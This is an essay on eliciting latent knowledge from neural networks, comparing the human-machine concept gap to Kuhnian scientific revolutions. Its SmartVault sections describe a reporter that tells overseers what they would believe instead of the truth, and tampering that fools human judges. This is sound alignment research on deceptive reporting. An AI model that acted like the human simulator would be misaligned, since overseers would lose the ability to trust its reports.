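# The limits of scientific revolutions as a model for the gap between human and machine concepts

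## The problem of reading what a model knows, and why it is compared to scientific revolutions

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that a training procedure adjusts, step by step, until the network does some task well: predicting the next word of a text, say, or the next frame of a video. The usual procedure, gradient descent, nudges every number a little in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. If it predicts well, its numbers must carry information about whatever it predicts, but that information does not come in sentences, and the engineers can watch the output without being able to tell what it rests on. Researchers in AI safety call the task of getting a model to report such information truthfully *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. ("Knowledge" is shorthand. It means that the network's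 internal state carries the information and that its predictions depend on it.)

People often explain this task by comparing it to changes of theory in the history of science. Ptolemy's astronomy put the earth at the centre and Copernicus's put the sun there, and an astronomer who had learned one system had to work out what the words of the other meant. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called some pairs of theories *incommensurable*, meaning that the key terms of one can't be translated into the other without loss. Working out what a machine knows can look like the same task, except that the concepts are less familiar. The comparison can encourage hope, since astronomers did manage to understand the other system, or pessimism, since some meaning may have been lost even between humans.

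### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem using an imaginary security system. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond, a camera, and far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so the owner trains an AI to operate them. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a network that takes in the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

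Some action sequences end with the diamond stolen and a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search may well pick one of them. But the predictor can only get that video right if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering, because a predictor that didn't account for the picture would have forecast an empty pedestal. The predictor therefore already has the information the owner lacks. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to them, but they don't want to have to keep adding sensors forever to guard against the security system's own actions.

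An alternative is to attach a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter needs training too, but people can only supply answers for scenes they understand. So engineers train it on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it still answers correctly on hard ones.

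Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. To illustrate, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows show what depends on what and probabilities show how strongly. The human's web has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's web might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The *direct translator* searches these points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options its position falls under, and gives that option as its answer. The *human simulator* uses only the action sequence and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

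On an easy scene, a person who sees the video and the actions can work out the truth, so the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answer and have identical training error. Their answers differ only where the thief fools the viewer, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training contains no such scene with a correct label, because the person labeling it would have been fooled too. If the labels contain a mistake, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander applies the point to chatbots, explaining that marking a thousand true answers right and a thousand false ones wrong rewards "say what is true" and "say what the person marking believes" equally.

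None of this proves that gradient descent would find the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. But they wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a plausible failure is enough for them to reject one. An obvious repair is to penalize complexity, since a human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, while a direct translator seems only to have to look things up. This penalty would still favour the human simulator if the predictor were large and strange enough. The human simulator's size depends only on the human, so it doesn't increase as the predictor grows, whereas the direct translator has to handle whatever variables the predictor uses and has no obvious limit on its size.

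### Ontologies and what they posit

Much therefore depends on how different the two sets of variables are. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, warns that *ontology*, the usual word for such a set, has two meanings. Philosophers use it for the study of what reality consists of, and computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. This report extends the second meaning to people and theories, so an ontology here is the set of things and properties that a person, theory or model uses to represent the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's internal concepts do not match the human concepts people use in their questions.

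An *observable* is something both sides can record, such as the video of the vault, or the position of Mars against the stars on a given night for followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus. A *latent variable* is something a model includes to explain the observables, such as the location of the diamond, or the path of Mars around the earth or the sun. Two models can agree about every observable and still have quite different latent variables. ELK is hard because the questions people care about concern latent variables, but training only required the predictor to get the video right.

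Neural networks often use a *distributed representation*, storing information as patterns across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. A latent variable such as the diamond's presence may therefore have no unit of its own, so researchers use *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept from a network's internal activity. They run the network on many scenes, record the activity, label each scene "diamond" or "no diamond", and fit the classifier to the labels. A probe is in effect a reporter that can answer a single question, and it has the same difficulty as any other reporter. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a single neuron that seems to stand for the diamond might stand for "a human thinks there is a diamond", and on easy scenes nobody could tell the difference.

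### How physics became the standard example

The comparison with changes in physics is older than ELK and began as a concern about goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) asks what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world but its goal refers to things in the old model. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and the basic description may not mention them at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, and it cannot plan until someone repairs the goal. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

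De Blanc also proposed a way to repair the goal. The old goal is a function U that assigns a value to each state of the old ontology. Given a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one, the new goal is U∘φ, which translates a new state with φ and then scores it with U. To choose φ, de Blanc looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the prediction back, the result should differ as little as possible from a prediction made entirely in the original model. The two models' predictions about the agent's sensors should also match.

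De Blanc tried this on a toy example, in which an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four locations, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that there are five locations. The best map that his program found sends each end to the corresponding end and splits the new middle location almost evenly between the two old middle ones, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent correctly goes on wanting the right end. De Blanc was pleased that mapping from one ontology to the other and back nearly restores the original information. That is fair for the four-location corridor, but by his own figures, the middle of the five-location corridor maps back to itself only about 28 percent of the time. The goal survives this loss because it never depended on the middle.

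De Blanc's criterion has a flaw that matters more for ELK. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that they show what they would show in a better state of the world. As Christiano and colleagues noticed, a map chosen to match predictions will translate the bad state into the better one. The human simulator, described ten years after de Blanc's criterion, fails in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where de Blanc worked (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), gave the problem its best-known form. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how one would specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose this goal because it seems precisely defined, since diamond is carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, the website where he posted this work, describes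 programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their AI represents a carbon atom as a basic token, type 6, and counts tokens of type 6 linked to four others. Then evidence for nuclear physics arrives. People would simply conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, but an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms cannot. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam, so it tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

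Arbital distinguishes between not knowing what diamonds ultimately consist of and knowing this but not knowing where diamonds appear in the agent's model. Only the first has much to do with revolutions in physics. The page also notes that a realistic agent would change its most efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of, a point that retellings tend to omit. The problem would therefore arise well before any new physics.

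Pärnpuu draws explicitly on the philosophy of science and describes replacing atoms with subatomic particles as a change of granularity. Such changes come in several kinds. Sometimes the old term reduces neatly to an arrangement of the new things. Sometimes many different arrangements would count as the old thing, which philosophers call multiple realizability. And sometimes the two vocabularies are incommensurable. Pärnpuu argues that "the" ontology identification problem covers all of these cases, and that they need different treatments. That is a good reason to distrust any argument that goes directly from scientific revolutions to a conclusion about machines.

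The physics example was standard by the time of the ELK report, and Christiano and colleagues kept it but gave it less weight. When ARC (the Alignment Research Center) announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report describes three kinds of mismatch. The paradigmatic one is a deep change in the understanding of the physical world, where people think in rigid bodies and fluids and the AI in atoms and the void, or people think in terms of today's particle physics and the AI in vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful picture and a good source of simplified examples, but think it unlikely. The AI might also think at a higher level than people do, forecasting society from principles about the spread of ideas without ever representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry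 most about a "messy" mismatch, in which neither way of thinking is a higher or lower level of the other. Rules of thumb for thinking might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or predictions might rest on a great many correlations with no hierarchy. They point to large language models, in which researchers had found some structure they recognized and a lot that they did not. They also grant that the familiar-concepts story might be true, and say they don't know enough to be confident either way.

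The paper explains in a footnote why a physics-style mismatch would be easier to handle. Its general concern is that gradient descent will find good predictors with less compute than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Changes in basic physics look like an exception. When physicists moved from solid bodies to atoms, they worked out along the way how atoms make up a solid body, so the new ontology was connected to the old one from the start. An AI that helped people do science this way might keep up with gradient descent, and then the gap would never open. If it did open, the right translation would probably be compact. "The diamond is wherever the carbon atoms form this lattice" is one rule that works everywhere, and a penalty on complexity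 has a fair chance of selecting it.

The idea that scientific revolutions are relatively easy cases is a guess, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". To defeat the complexity penalty, the report describes a predictor that works in low-level physics and a reporter that must count the people in a room, then adds layers between them (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) until the translation becomes unwieldy. It concedes that this example is unrealistic and that nobody could keep adding layers forever. "Relatively easy" therefore has to mean easier than the messy cases, and no experiment supports the claim. If the guess is right, it weakens the case for hope more than the case for gloom. The fact that physicists found their way from Newton to Einstein would be little evidence about harder cases, but if even these orderly replacements lost something that mattered,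 the messy ones should lose more.

### Hope, gloom and a way of judging

In *Natural Latents* (2025), the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell use the comparison hopefully. They ask when one agent can be sure of translating another agent's concepts, and one of their opening questions is when scientific concepts are guaranteed to carry over into new theories, as Newtonian gravity does into general relativity. For weak gravity and speeds far below that of light, Einstein's equations give very nearly Newton's results, and engineers still use Newton's concepts every day. The researchers have other reasons for hope. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidates for its meaning before they hear it, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. But Wentworth and Lorell do not treat any of this as a guarantee.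 They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine for the opposite worry, that models with exactly the same predictions can work in radically different ways inside. They use the physics example only to illustrate their question, and go on to prove a theorem about when translation must be possible.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes in item 33 that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He calls the AI alien on a staggering scale, and adds that whatever lies inside GPT-3, an early large language model, would very likely not translate well into human thinking even if the numbers were no obstacle. He states the general claim without qualification, hedges the one about GPT-3, and offers no measurement for either. In item 36, he argues that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design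 of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of nature they have never heard of. He is writing there about defending oneself against a cleverer opponent, but the example applies easily to reading that opponent's mind. He also says that he claims nothing to be impossible in principle, only out of reach in the time available. A short, more philosophical essay from HfG Karlsruhe, a German school of art and design, asks whether Feyerabend's incommensurability might apply to the activity between a network's layers, which could then turn out to be unintelligible to human reason.

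Arguments like these are hard to settle by trading examples, because the history of science has plenty for both sides. One can instead identify the lesson each argument draws from the history, find the condition that made that lesson true in the historical case, and judge the argument by testing whether a learned model meets that condition.

The lesson of general relativity is that a better theory keeps the old concepts as approximations, so a translation between the two exists. Physicists could find that translation because they had both theories written as equations, knew how the symbols in each connect to measurements, and could calculate what happens as speeds and fields become small. Researchers can see all the numbers in a trained network, but the numbers have no labels for what they measure. The test is therefore whether researchers can find internal variables that behave like ours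 over some range of situations, and how wide that range is. The lesson of the air conditioner is that a complete design may explain nothing to a reader who lacks the physics. But readers can learn physics, so the test here is how much effort people need to learn a model's concepts, and whether a series of steps would get them there. Finding that it takes a few months of study should lead to a very different conclusion from finding that no teachable steps exist.

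The condition has to be chosen carefully, because a determined optimist or pessimist can always pick one that supports their view. A fair check is to ask whether the history would have turned out the same without it. Copernicus worked partly from planetary positions that Ptolemy had recorded. Without such shared observations, there would have been little basis for comparing the two systems, so shared observations count. Copernicus's position as a canon of Frombork cathedral does not count, because his astronomy would have succeeded without it.

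## What let scientists understand theories other than their own

Thomas Kuhn arrived at the idea of incommensurability while struggling to understand Aristotle. As a physics graduate student in the 1940s, he kept finding passages that looked like nonsense, though he couldn't believe that someone of Aristotle's ability would write nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he had misunderstood a few central words. He had taken "motion" to mean change of place, as any physicist would, but the Greek word, *kinesis*, also covers growth, shrinkage, coming into being and decay. When he read it that way, the text suddenly made sense to him.

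Kuhn, a trained physicist, misread a text for reasons that had nothing to do with ability, and later learned to read it. He spent most of the next fifty years trying to explain how both were possible, and his explanation changed a good deal.

### The view of 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "incommensurable" to cover changes in problems, concepts and perception, which he thought happened together. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain why bodies attract one another, and many people rejected Newton's theory because it didn't. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they stopped treating the question as scientific, until general relativity answered it. The two sides therefore disagreed about what a theory of mechanics should do, as well as about which theory was true.

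Scientists' concepts changed along with their problems. They define terms such as "mass" or "chemical compound" partly through related terms, so changing the use of one changes the use of the others. Kuhn also thought that training affects what scientists see. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both worked with the gas we call oxygen. Priestley saw air that had lost its phlogiston, the substance that chemists of his day believed burning things give off, while Lavoisier saw a new gas. Kuhn compared such differences to the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. But he points out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a person looking at the drawing can switch between the two at will, and may even learn to see only the lines on the paper. He thought scientists have nothing that corresponds to the lines, because every description of an observation already depends on some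 theory.

Critics took this to mean that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution cannot talk to each other. The philosopher Carl Hempel asked how such people could ever have lunch together and discuss each other's views. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, thinks Kuhn is partly to blame for this reading because he compared a change of theory to a religious conversion. But Kuhn described schools with different assumptions more mildly, as "always slightly at cross-purposes". In the Postscript he added in 1969, he advised scientists whose communication had broken down to recognize each other as members of different language communities and become translators. He later decided that "translating" was the wrong word for what he had done with Aristotle.

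Paul Feyerabend, who also began writing of incommensurable theories in 1962, meant something narrower. He called two theories incommensurable if neither follows from the other and their predictions have no logical relation, because the words in each prediction get their meaning from its theory. To an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that its impetus pushed it toward its natural place. To a Newtonian, it means that gravity pulled it toward the centre of the earth. So a Newtonian who says "the ball did not fall down" isn't, strictly speaking, contradicting an Aristotelian who says that it did. Feyerabend thought one person could use both sets of concepts on different occasions, though never in the same argument. He wanted scientists to develop incommensurable rivals to established theories, since it might take such a rival to show what was wrong with them. The Karlsruhe essay's suggestion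 that neural networks might be unintelligible to us doesn't follow from his definition.

### Kinds that may not overlap

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, limits the claim to *kind terms*, which are words for sorts of thing, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". In English, nearly all of them can take "a" or "an", either alone or in a phrase like "a gold ring". Under what he calls the *no-overlap principle*, two kinds may share members only if one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog", so no dog is also a cat and no gold ring is also a silver ring.

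The principle exists because kind terms come with expectations. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can predict a great deal about it. If some animals were both dogs and cats, two conflicting sets of predictions would apply to them. So naturalists who encountered the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, had to redesign part of their classification rather than just add a word to it.

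The principle seems too strong if it applies to all language. Many dogs are pets, and so are many cats, and this overlap causes no trouble. Kuhn intended the principle to cover artifacts and social kinds as well as natural ones, which is hard to defend. His argument about science needs only a weaker version that covers the kinds in a single theory's laws.

Incommensurability in this later form, which philosophers call *taxonomic incommensurability*, arises when two theories sort the same things into kinds that cut across each other. Some sentences in one theory's vocabulary then have no equivalent in the other's, and borrowing the missing word doesn't help, because it would overlap with a word already in use. Kuhn took an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons, who noted that "the cat sat on the mat" has no exact French translation. A French speaker can describe any particular case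 accurately using *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, but no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations where the English one is.

This failure is much more local than the one Hempel had in mind. Kuhn says there are "always a great many" areas where the two vocabularies match. Commentators disagree about whether he had meant this all along. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that he had, and finds good evidence in Kuhn's 1962 examples. Lavoisier was convinced that burning bodies absorb some part of the atmosphere well before he had the concept of oxygen and could say which part it was. If the revolution had replaced all his concepts, he couldn't have asked the question it answered.

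In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn explains why students of Newtonian mechanics cannot learn "force", "mass" and "weight" one at a time. Before they start, they need words for physical objects, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe speed and acceleration. They then learn very little from definitions. A teacher who already uses the terms shows them examples, such as a stretched spring or a muscular push, and also has to rid them of a strong intuition. Children, like Aristotelians, think that a thrown stone needs a force to keep it moving and that a spinning top does not. For a Newtonian, both motions involve forces, and the only force-free motion is in a straight line at constant speed, which nobody can see directly except in interplanetary space. Kuhn still remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to demonstrate this.

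Students learn the quantitative meanings together with the laws, and they can do so by different routes. One student learns the second law, F = ma, as part of what "mass" means, where a body's mass is the known force on it divided by the acceleration that the force produces. The student later learns, as a discovery about the world, that bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses. Another student learns "mass" through gravitational attraction and later learns F = ma as a discovery about the world. The two can work together for years without noticing the difference. Kuhn compares such people to travellers who can all find Chicago even though their maps have different grids.

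Suppose the moon's orbit departs from the predictions. The student who learned "mass" through F = ma can consider changing the law of gravity, but cannot change F = ma without changing what "mass" means. The other student can consider changing F = ma, but would have to give "mass" a new meaning to change the law of gravity. If neither change works, physicists have to revise both laws, and they cannot keep the old vocabulary. Some symbols in Einstein's equations look like Newton's but apply to the world differently. The two students are invented, and Kuhn grants that real students learn by a mixture of routes, but the example shows why a translator cannot carry over the meaning of a term like "mass" by itself.

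### The word "planet"

Ptolemy and Copernicus both used the word "planet", and they applied it to different bodies.

| Body | Planet for Ptolemy | Planet for Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | yes | no |
| Moon | yes | no |
| Earth | no | yes |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | yes | yes |

For Ptolemy, planets are bodies that wander against the background of the fixed stars and travel around the earth, so the sun and the moon are planets and the earth cannot be one. For Copernicus, planets travel around the sun. Ptolemy counts seven planets and Copernicus counts six, and five of these are the same.

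A modern reader can recover much of what Ptolemy meant. His "Mars" is our Mars, which we can check by comparing his recorded positions with modern calculations. The reader can also work out which bodies he called planets and why. But one system's laws can't be stated in the other's vocabulary. Kuhn's example is the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the sun". Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, so with his meaning of "planet", the sentence implies that the sun travels around itself. It also leaves out the earth, whose motion was Copernicus's most startling claim.

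If we add Copernicus's term to Ptolemy's vocabulary under another name, such as "heliocentric planet", Mars belongs to two kinds, neither of which contains the other. We should then expect it to travel around the earth because it is a planet, and around the sun because it is a heliocentric planet. The no-overlap principle rules this out. To use both words, we would have to stop using one of them to predict how bodies move.

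Copernicus's claim can be stated without the word "planet" by listing the bodies: "Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun." A Ptolemaic astronomer had a name for everything in that sentence, and could have understood it and thought it false. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that Copernicus's discovery could not be communicated at all. But the list gives no reason why those six bodies belong together, and it doesn't cover a seventh. When astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, anyone who classed it as a planet in Copernicus's sense could infer that it went around the sun, which they could not have inferred from the list.

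Philosophers call a term *projectible* if it supports inferences from cases we have examined to cases we haven't. Kuhn compares the historian's use of an old kind term to the philosopher's use of "grue", an invented word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Anybody can learn to use "grue" correctly without expecting emeralds first examined after that date to be grue. Similarly, a historian can say exactly what Ptolemy would have called a planet without using his category to make predictions.

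The loss therefore affects the laws, while statements about particular bodies are mostly preserved. In the SmartVault, the question "Where is the diamond?" is more like "Where is Mars?" than "What is a planet?", although both astronomers could see Mars.

### Learning a language without translating it

Davidson (1974), in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", raised a seemingly fatal objection. He wrote that Kuhn is brilliant at describing how things were before a revolution using "our post-revolutionary idiom". If modern English can explain Aristotle, the objection goes, then Aristotle's concepts were translatable. Hilary Putnam called it totally incoherent to describe Galileo's notions at length after declaring them incommensurable with ours. If we really couldn't translate the scientists of the past, Putnam thought, we could see them only as animals that respond to stimuli.

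Kuhn's answer was that he had learned Aristotle's language without translating it. Translation, in his strict sense, requires a manual that gives, for each string of words in one language, a string in the other that can replace it without making a true statement false. W. V. Quine had imagined a linguist who works out an unknown language by watching its speakers, and had concluded that many incompatible manuals would fit everything they do. Kuhn thought there might be no such manual, but that the linguist was really learning a language and might well succeed without one. The linguist would then be bilingual, and would always have to remember which vocabulary was being used. On this account, a historian who explains Aristotle in English is teaching readers some of Aristotle's vocabulary.

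Sankey (1991) argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that understanding a language doesn't require translating it, because translation relates two languages while understanding relates a speaker to one. Children, for example, learn their first language without having another to translate it into. Rival scientists also usually share a natural language and differ in the small technical vocabularies within it. They can use the shared language to discuss those vocabularies, so Davidson's point doesn't refute Kuhn. One can say in English that Ptolemy's "planet" included the sun, even though the English word "planet" doesn't.

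A second objection that Sankey considers starts from the principle that anything a person can think, a person can say in any natural language. If so, we can translate whatever we understand. Sankey is willing to grant the principle for natural languages, because they can borrow new words without limit. He denies it for the vocabulary of a single theory, which cannot include names for things that could not exist if the theory were true. A third objection comes from Davidson's *principle of charity*, on which we can find out what speakers mean only if we assume that most of what they say is true as we see it. Sankey thinks this is bad advice for interpreting scientists, since even the best past theories have mostly turned out false. He recommends assuming instead that the scientists' beliefs were reasonable given their evidence.

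These replies work, but they also make the thesis less alarming. If English can expand to include both vocabularies, a modern reader can understand everything Ptolemy meant, and loses only the ability to use both sets of laws at once.

Kuhn wrote that two vocabularies "must overlap in major ways" for someone who knows one to learn the other, because otherwise the learner would have no bridgeheads from which to start. He assumed that part of this overlap is biological and comes from a common evolutionary past, and that the rest comes from education. He also limited his account to knowledge that exists in words or related symbols. His evidence for the overlap is that historians do learn old vocabularies. That inference is sound for Aristotle's readers, but it depends on their having succeeded, so it gives no reason to expect a similar overlap between sets of concepts that nobody has yet managed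 to connect.

Kindi questions the strict notion of translation itself, treating a concept as a series of uses that people keep extending to new cases, and translation as one more extension. Kuhn's critics assumed that a translator has to carry a fixed core of meaning from one language to the other, and worried that incommensurable theories share no such core. Kindi compares translation between theories to translating a joke. No general method exists for turning an English joke into a French one, but a good translator often finds a French joke that serves the purpose. This seems right about translators, but it shifts the difficulty to deciding what purpose the translation has to serve, and an astronomer and a historian might decide that differently.

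### Whether reference settles the matter

Many philosophers have thought that incommensurability is harmless because theories can be about the same things even when they share no meanings. They rely mainly on the *causal theory of reference*, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed. On this theory, people attach a word to a sample ("let's call this stuff gold"), and later speakers inherit the connection. The word then refers to whatever the sample really was, even if everything people believed about it was wrong.

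Kuhn liked the theory more than his critics expected. McDowell quotes him calling it "a great advance", and he granted that it could trace the earth, the moon, Mercury and other individual bodies through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind "planet". The theory also works for "gold", because people in many cultures used that word for easily recognizable samples, and chemists who identified gold as the element with atomic number 79 hardly changed which samples counted as gold.

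"Water" is a harder case. In 1750, chemists considered liquidity essential to water. "H₂O" also refers to ice and steam, and chemists did not accept that one substance could be solid, liquid or gas until they reorganized their whole classification in the 1780s. If we say that the chemists of 1750 were talking about liquid H₂O, we need two properties to fix the kind, and we must again ask which properties of a thing are essential. The causal theory was supposed to make that question unnecessary. Kuhn called changes like the one in the 1780s *redubbing*, because people reattach an old word to a different set of things.

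In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a term that seems to refer to nothing can still refer to something on some occasions. When Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" for the gas that he had collected and breathed, he was talking about oxygen. When he meant whatever remains after air loses its phlogiston, he was talking about nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. A modern chemist can therefore go through the old texts and say what, if anything, each use of the term referred to.

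Kuhn agreed that this identifies many of the referents but denied that it produces a translation. As Kindi reports his argument, some statements of phlogiston chemistry can easily be put into modern terms. Others can't, because "principle" no longer has any chemical meaning and "element" has acquired new functions. A term that had several uses in the old chemistry has no single modern replacement, and a reader who substitutes a different modern term for each use loses the connections that made the old term useful.

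Sankey accepts that such theories are untranslatable but argues that we can still compare them. Two claims can conflict if their terms refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in meaning. In later work, including a 2018 paper on the "demise" of the incommensurability thesis, he concluded that the causal theory resolves what remained of the problem. McDowell disagrees, because ruling out incommensurability in a particular case requires showing that no redubbing took place, which can't be done with the causal theory alone. Attaching a word to a kind also takes more than one sample. A person who sees a galvanometer needle move and hears that "electric charge" caused it couldn't then recognize charge in a thunderstorm, and would also have to learn that a magnet can move the needle.

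Sankey and McDowell are both partly right about the planets. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers referred to the same Mars and disagreed about its path, so they could compare their theories in the way Sankey describes, which is most of what a working astronomer needs. But we can't use agreement about Mars to work out what belongs to a kind that only one of the theories recognizes, and McDowell's demand is reasonable for such kinds.

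### Trading zones and gradual change

In his late work, Kuhn compared revolutions to the formation of new species. A field splits, each branch develops its own vocabulary, and specialists in different branches can no longer communicate fully. He thought this barrier helps because it lets each group develop tools for its own problems. Yet specialists from different fields work together every day, and Kuhn's picture does little to explain how.

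Peter Galison, a historian of physics, argued in *Image and Logic* (1997) that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers are separate communities that cooperate by developing a limited common jargon. He compared this jargon to a pidgin, the simplified language that grows up among traders. He borrowed the term *trading zone* from anthropologists' studies of peoples who exchange goods that mean quite different things to each of them. An experimenter can give a theorist a useful measurement without either having to master the other's way of thinking. The method works only as well as each side can tell whether an exchange succeeded, and it gives neither side any understanding of what they don't trade.

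Other writers deny that the breaks between theories were as sharp as Kuhn claimed. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whose 1935 book on the making of a scientific fact influenced Kuhn, had already described an old concept of disease as incommensurable with its successor. But Fleck thought that groups of people change meanings together, gradually and continually. The philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian traced the concept of the electromagnetic field from Michael Faraday through James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz to Einstein in *Faraday to Einstein* (1984). Faraday's and Einstein's concepts differ greatly, but she found reasoned steps all the way from one to the other.

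Gradual change is compatible with more of Kuhn than it seems. Latin turned into Italian without any generation failing to understand its parents, yet an Italian today has to study to read Cicero. Kuhn's own sudden understanding came from jumping straight from modern physics to ancient Greek physics, which the physicists who lived through the changes did not do. Gradual change doesn't make the earliest and latest theories translatable into each other, but it does leave intermediate steps that a student can follow.

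### Eight lessons and their conditions

Optimists can draw four lessons from this history:

1. People can learn to use a vocabulary that they cannot translate, as Kuhn did with Aristotle's. They could do so because most of their other words, and the biology behind them, already matched those of the people they were reading.
2. Theories that classify things differently can still be about the same things, so that we can compare what they predict. With the planets, this worked because astronomers on both sides could find Mars in the sky without relying on either theory.
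3. A large change in concepts can break down into small steps that a student can retrace. The condition was that, at every stage, there were people who actually thought in the intermediate concepts and left a record of them.
4. People can cooperate without fully understanding each other. In the trading zones, the exchanges were narrow, and each side could judge for itself whether it had received what it needed.

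Pessimists can draw four others:

5. Some laws of one theory have no statement in the vocabulary of another. This depended on both theories sorting things into kinds that carry conflicting expectations and may not overlap.
6. Nobody can learn the central terms of a theory one at a time. That was true of "force" and "mass" because students learn how to apply each of them through laws that contain the others.
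7. Learning a vocabulary takes people who already use it, or at least their writings. This held because words and examples were the only route to what Aristotle meant, since no historian could look inside his head.
8. A reader can misunderstand a theory for a long time without noticing. The condition was that both theories used the same words and mostly agreed in ordinary cases, so that the mistake showed only in a few strange passages, which readers could blame on the author.

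## Whether people and models notice the same things

Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could argue about Mars because both could find it in the sky. Kuhn thought that training affects what scientists see, but Priestley and Lavoisier could still have handed each other a jar of the gas they disagreed about. They also had the same kind of eyes, and one person can usually tell what another is pointing at.

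A network may respond to different features than people do, even when both get the same images and text. This would defeat the hopeful argument that, because the data are shared, people should be able to point at things in the data and work out which of the network's internal patterns correspond to them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a hypothetical network that separates photographs of sweaters from photographs of shoes. The network could rely on the shapes that define the two classes, or on laces and pleats, which people also use as clues. It could also rely on a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or on an accident of the collection, such as the background colour. It might give the right answers in every case.

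The simplest test, comparing a network's answers with people's, can't show much by itself about whether they notice the same things. Freiesleben cites a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Its answers would match a person's as long as snow appeared behind one species and not the other. The SmartVault's two reporters pose the same problem, since they agree on every scene in training.

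### The odd-one-out task

A more searching test compares which things people and models treat as alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table. The person pairs the tomato with the milk because both are food, and picks the table. If wine replaces the table, the person may pair the milk with the wine and pick the tomato. Varying the third object changes the context in which the other two are compared, and so reveals many different ways in which two things can be alike.

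A network can do the task without instructions. Researchers feed it the three images and record its activity for each one as a list of numbers. For each pair of images, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results, which gives a large total when the same units are active for both. They take the pair with the largest total and count the third object as the network's choice. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches a person's.

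Choosing at random gives a score of 33.3 percent, and no network can reach 100 because people disagree with one another. To measure that disagreement, researchers show the same three objects to many people. If 60 out of 100 people pick the table as the odd one out, 30 pick the tomato and 10 pick the milk, the best answer matches only 60 of them. Most of these studies use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), give the highest achievable score on it as 67.22 percent, with a margin of about one point. A network that scores 50 percent is therefore about halfway between chance and the maximum.

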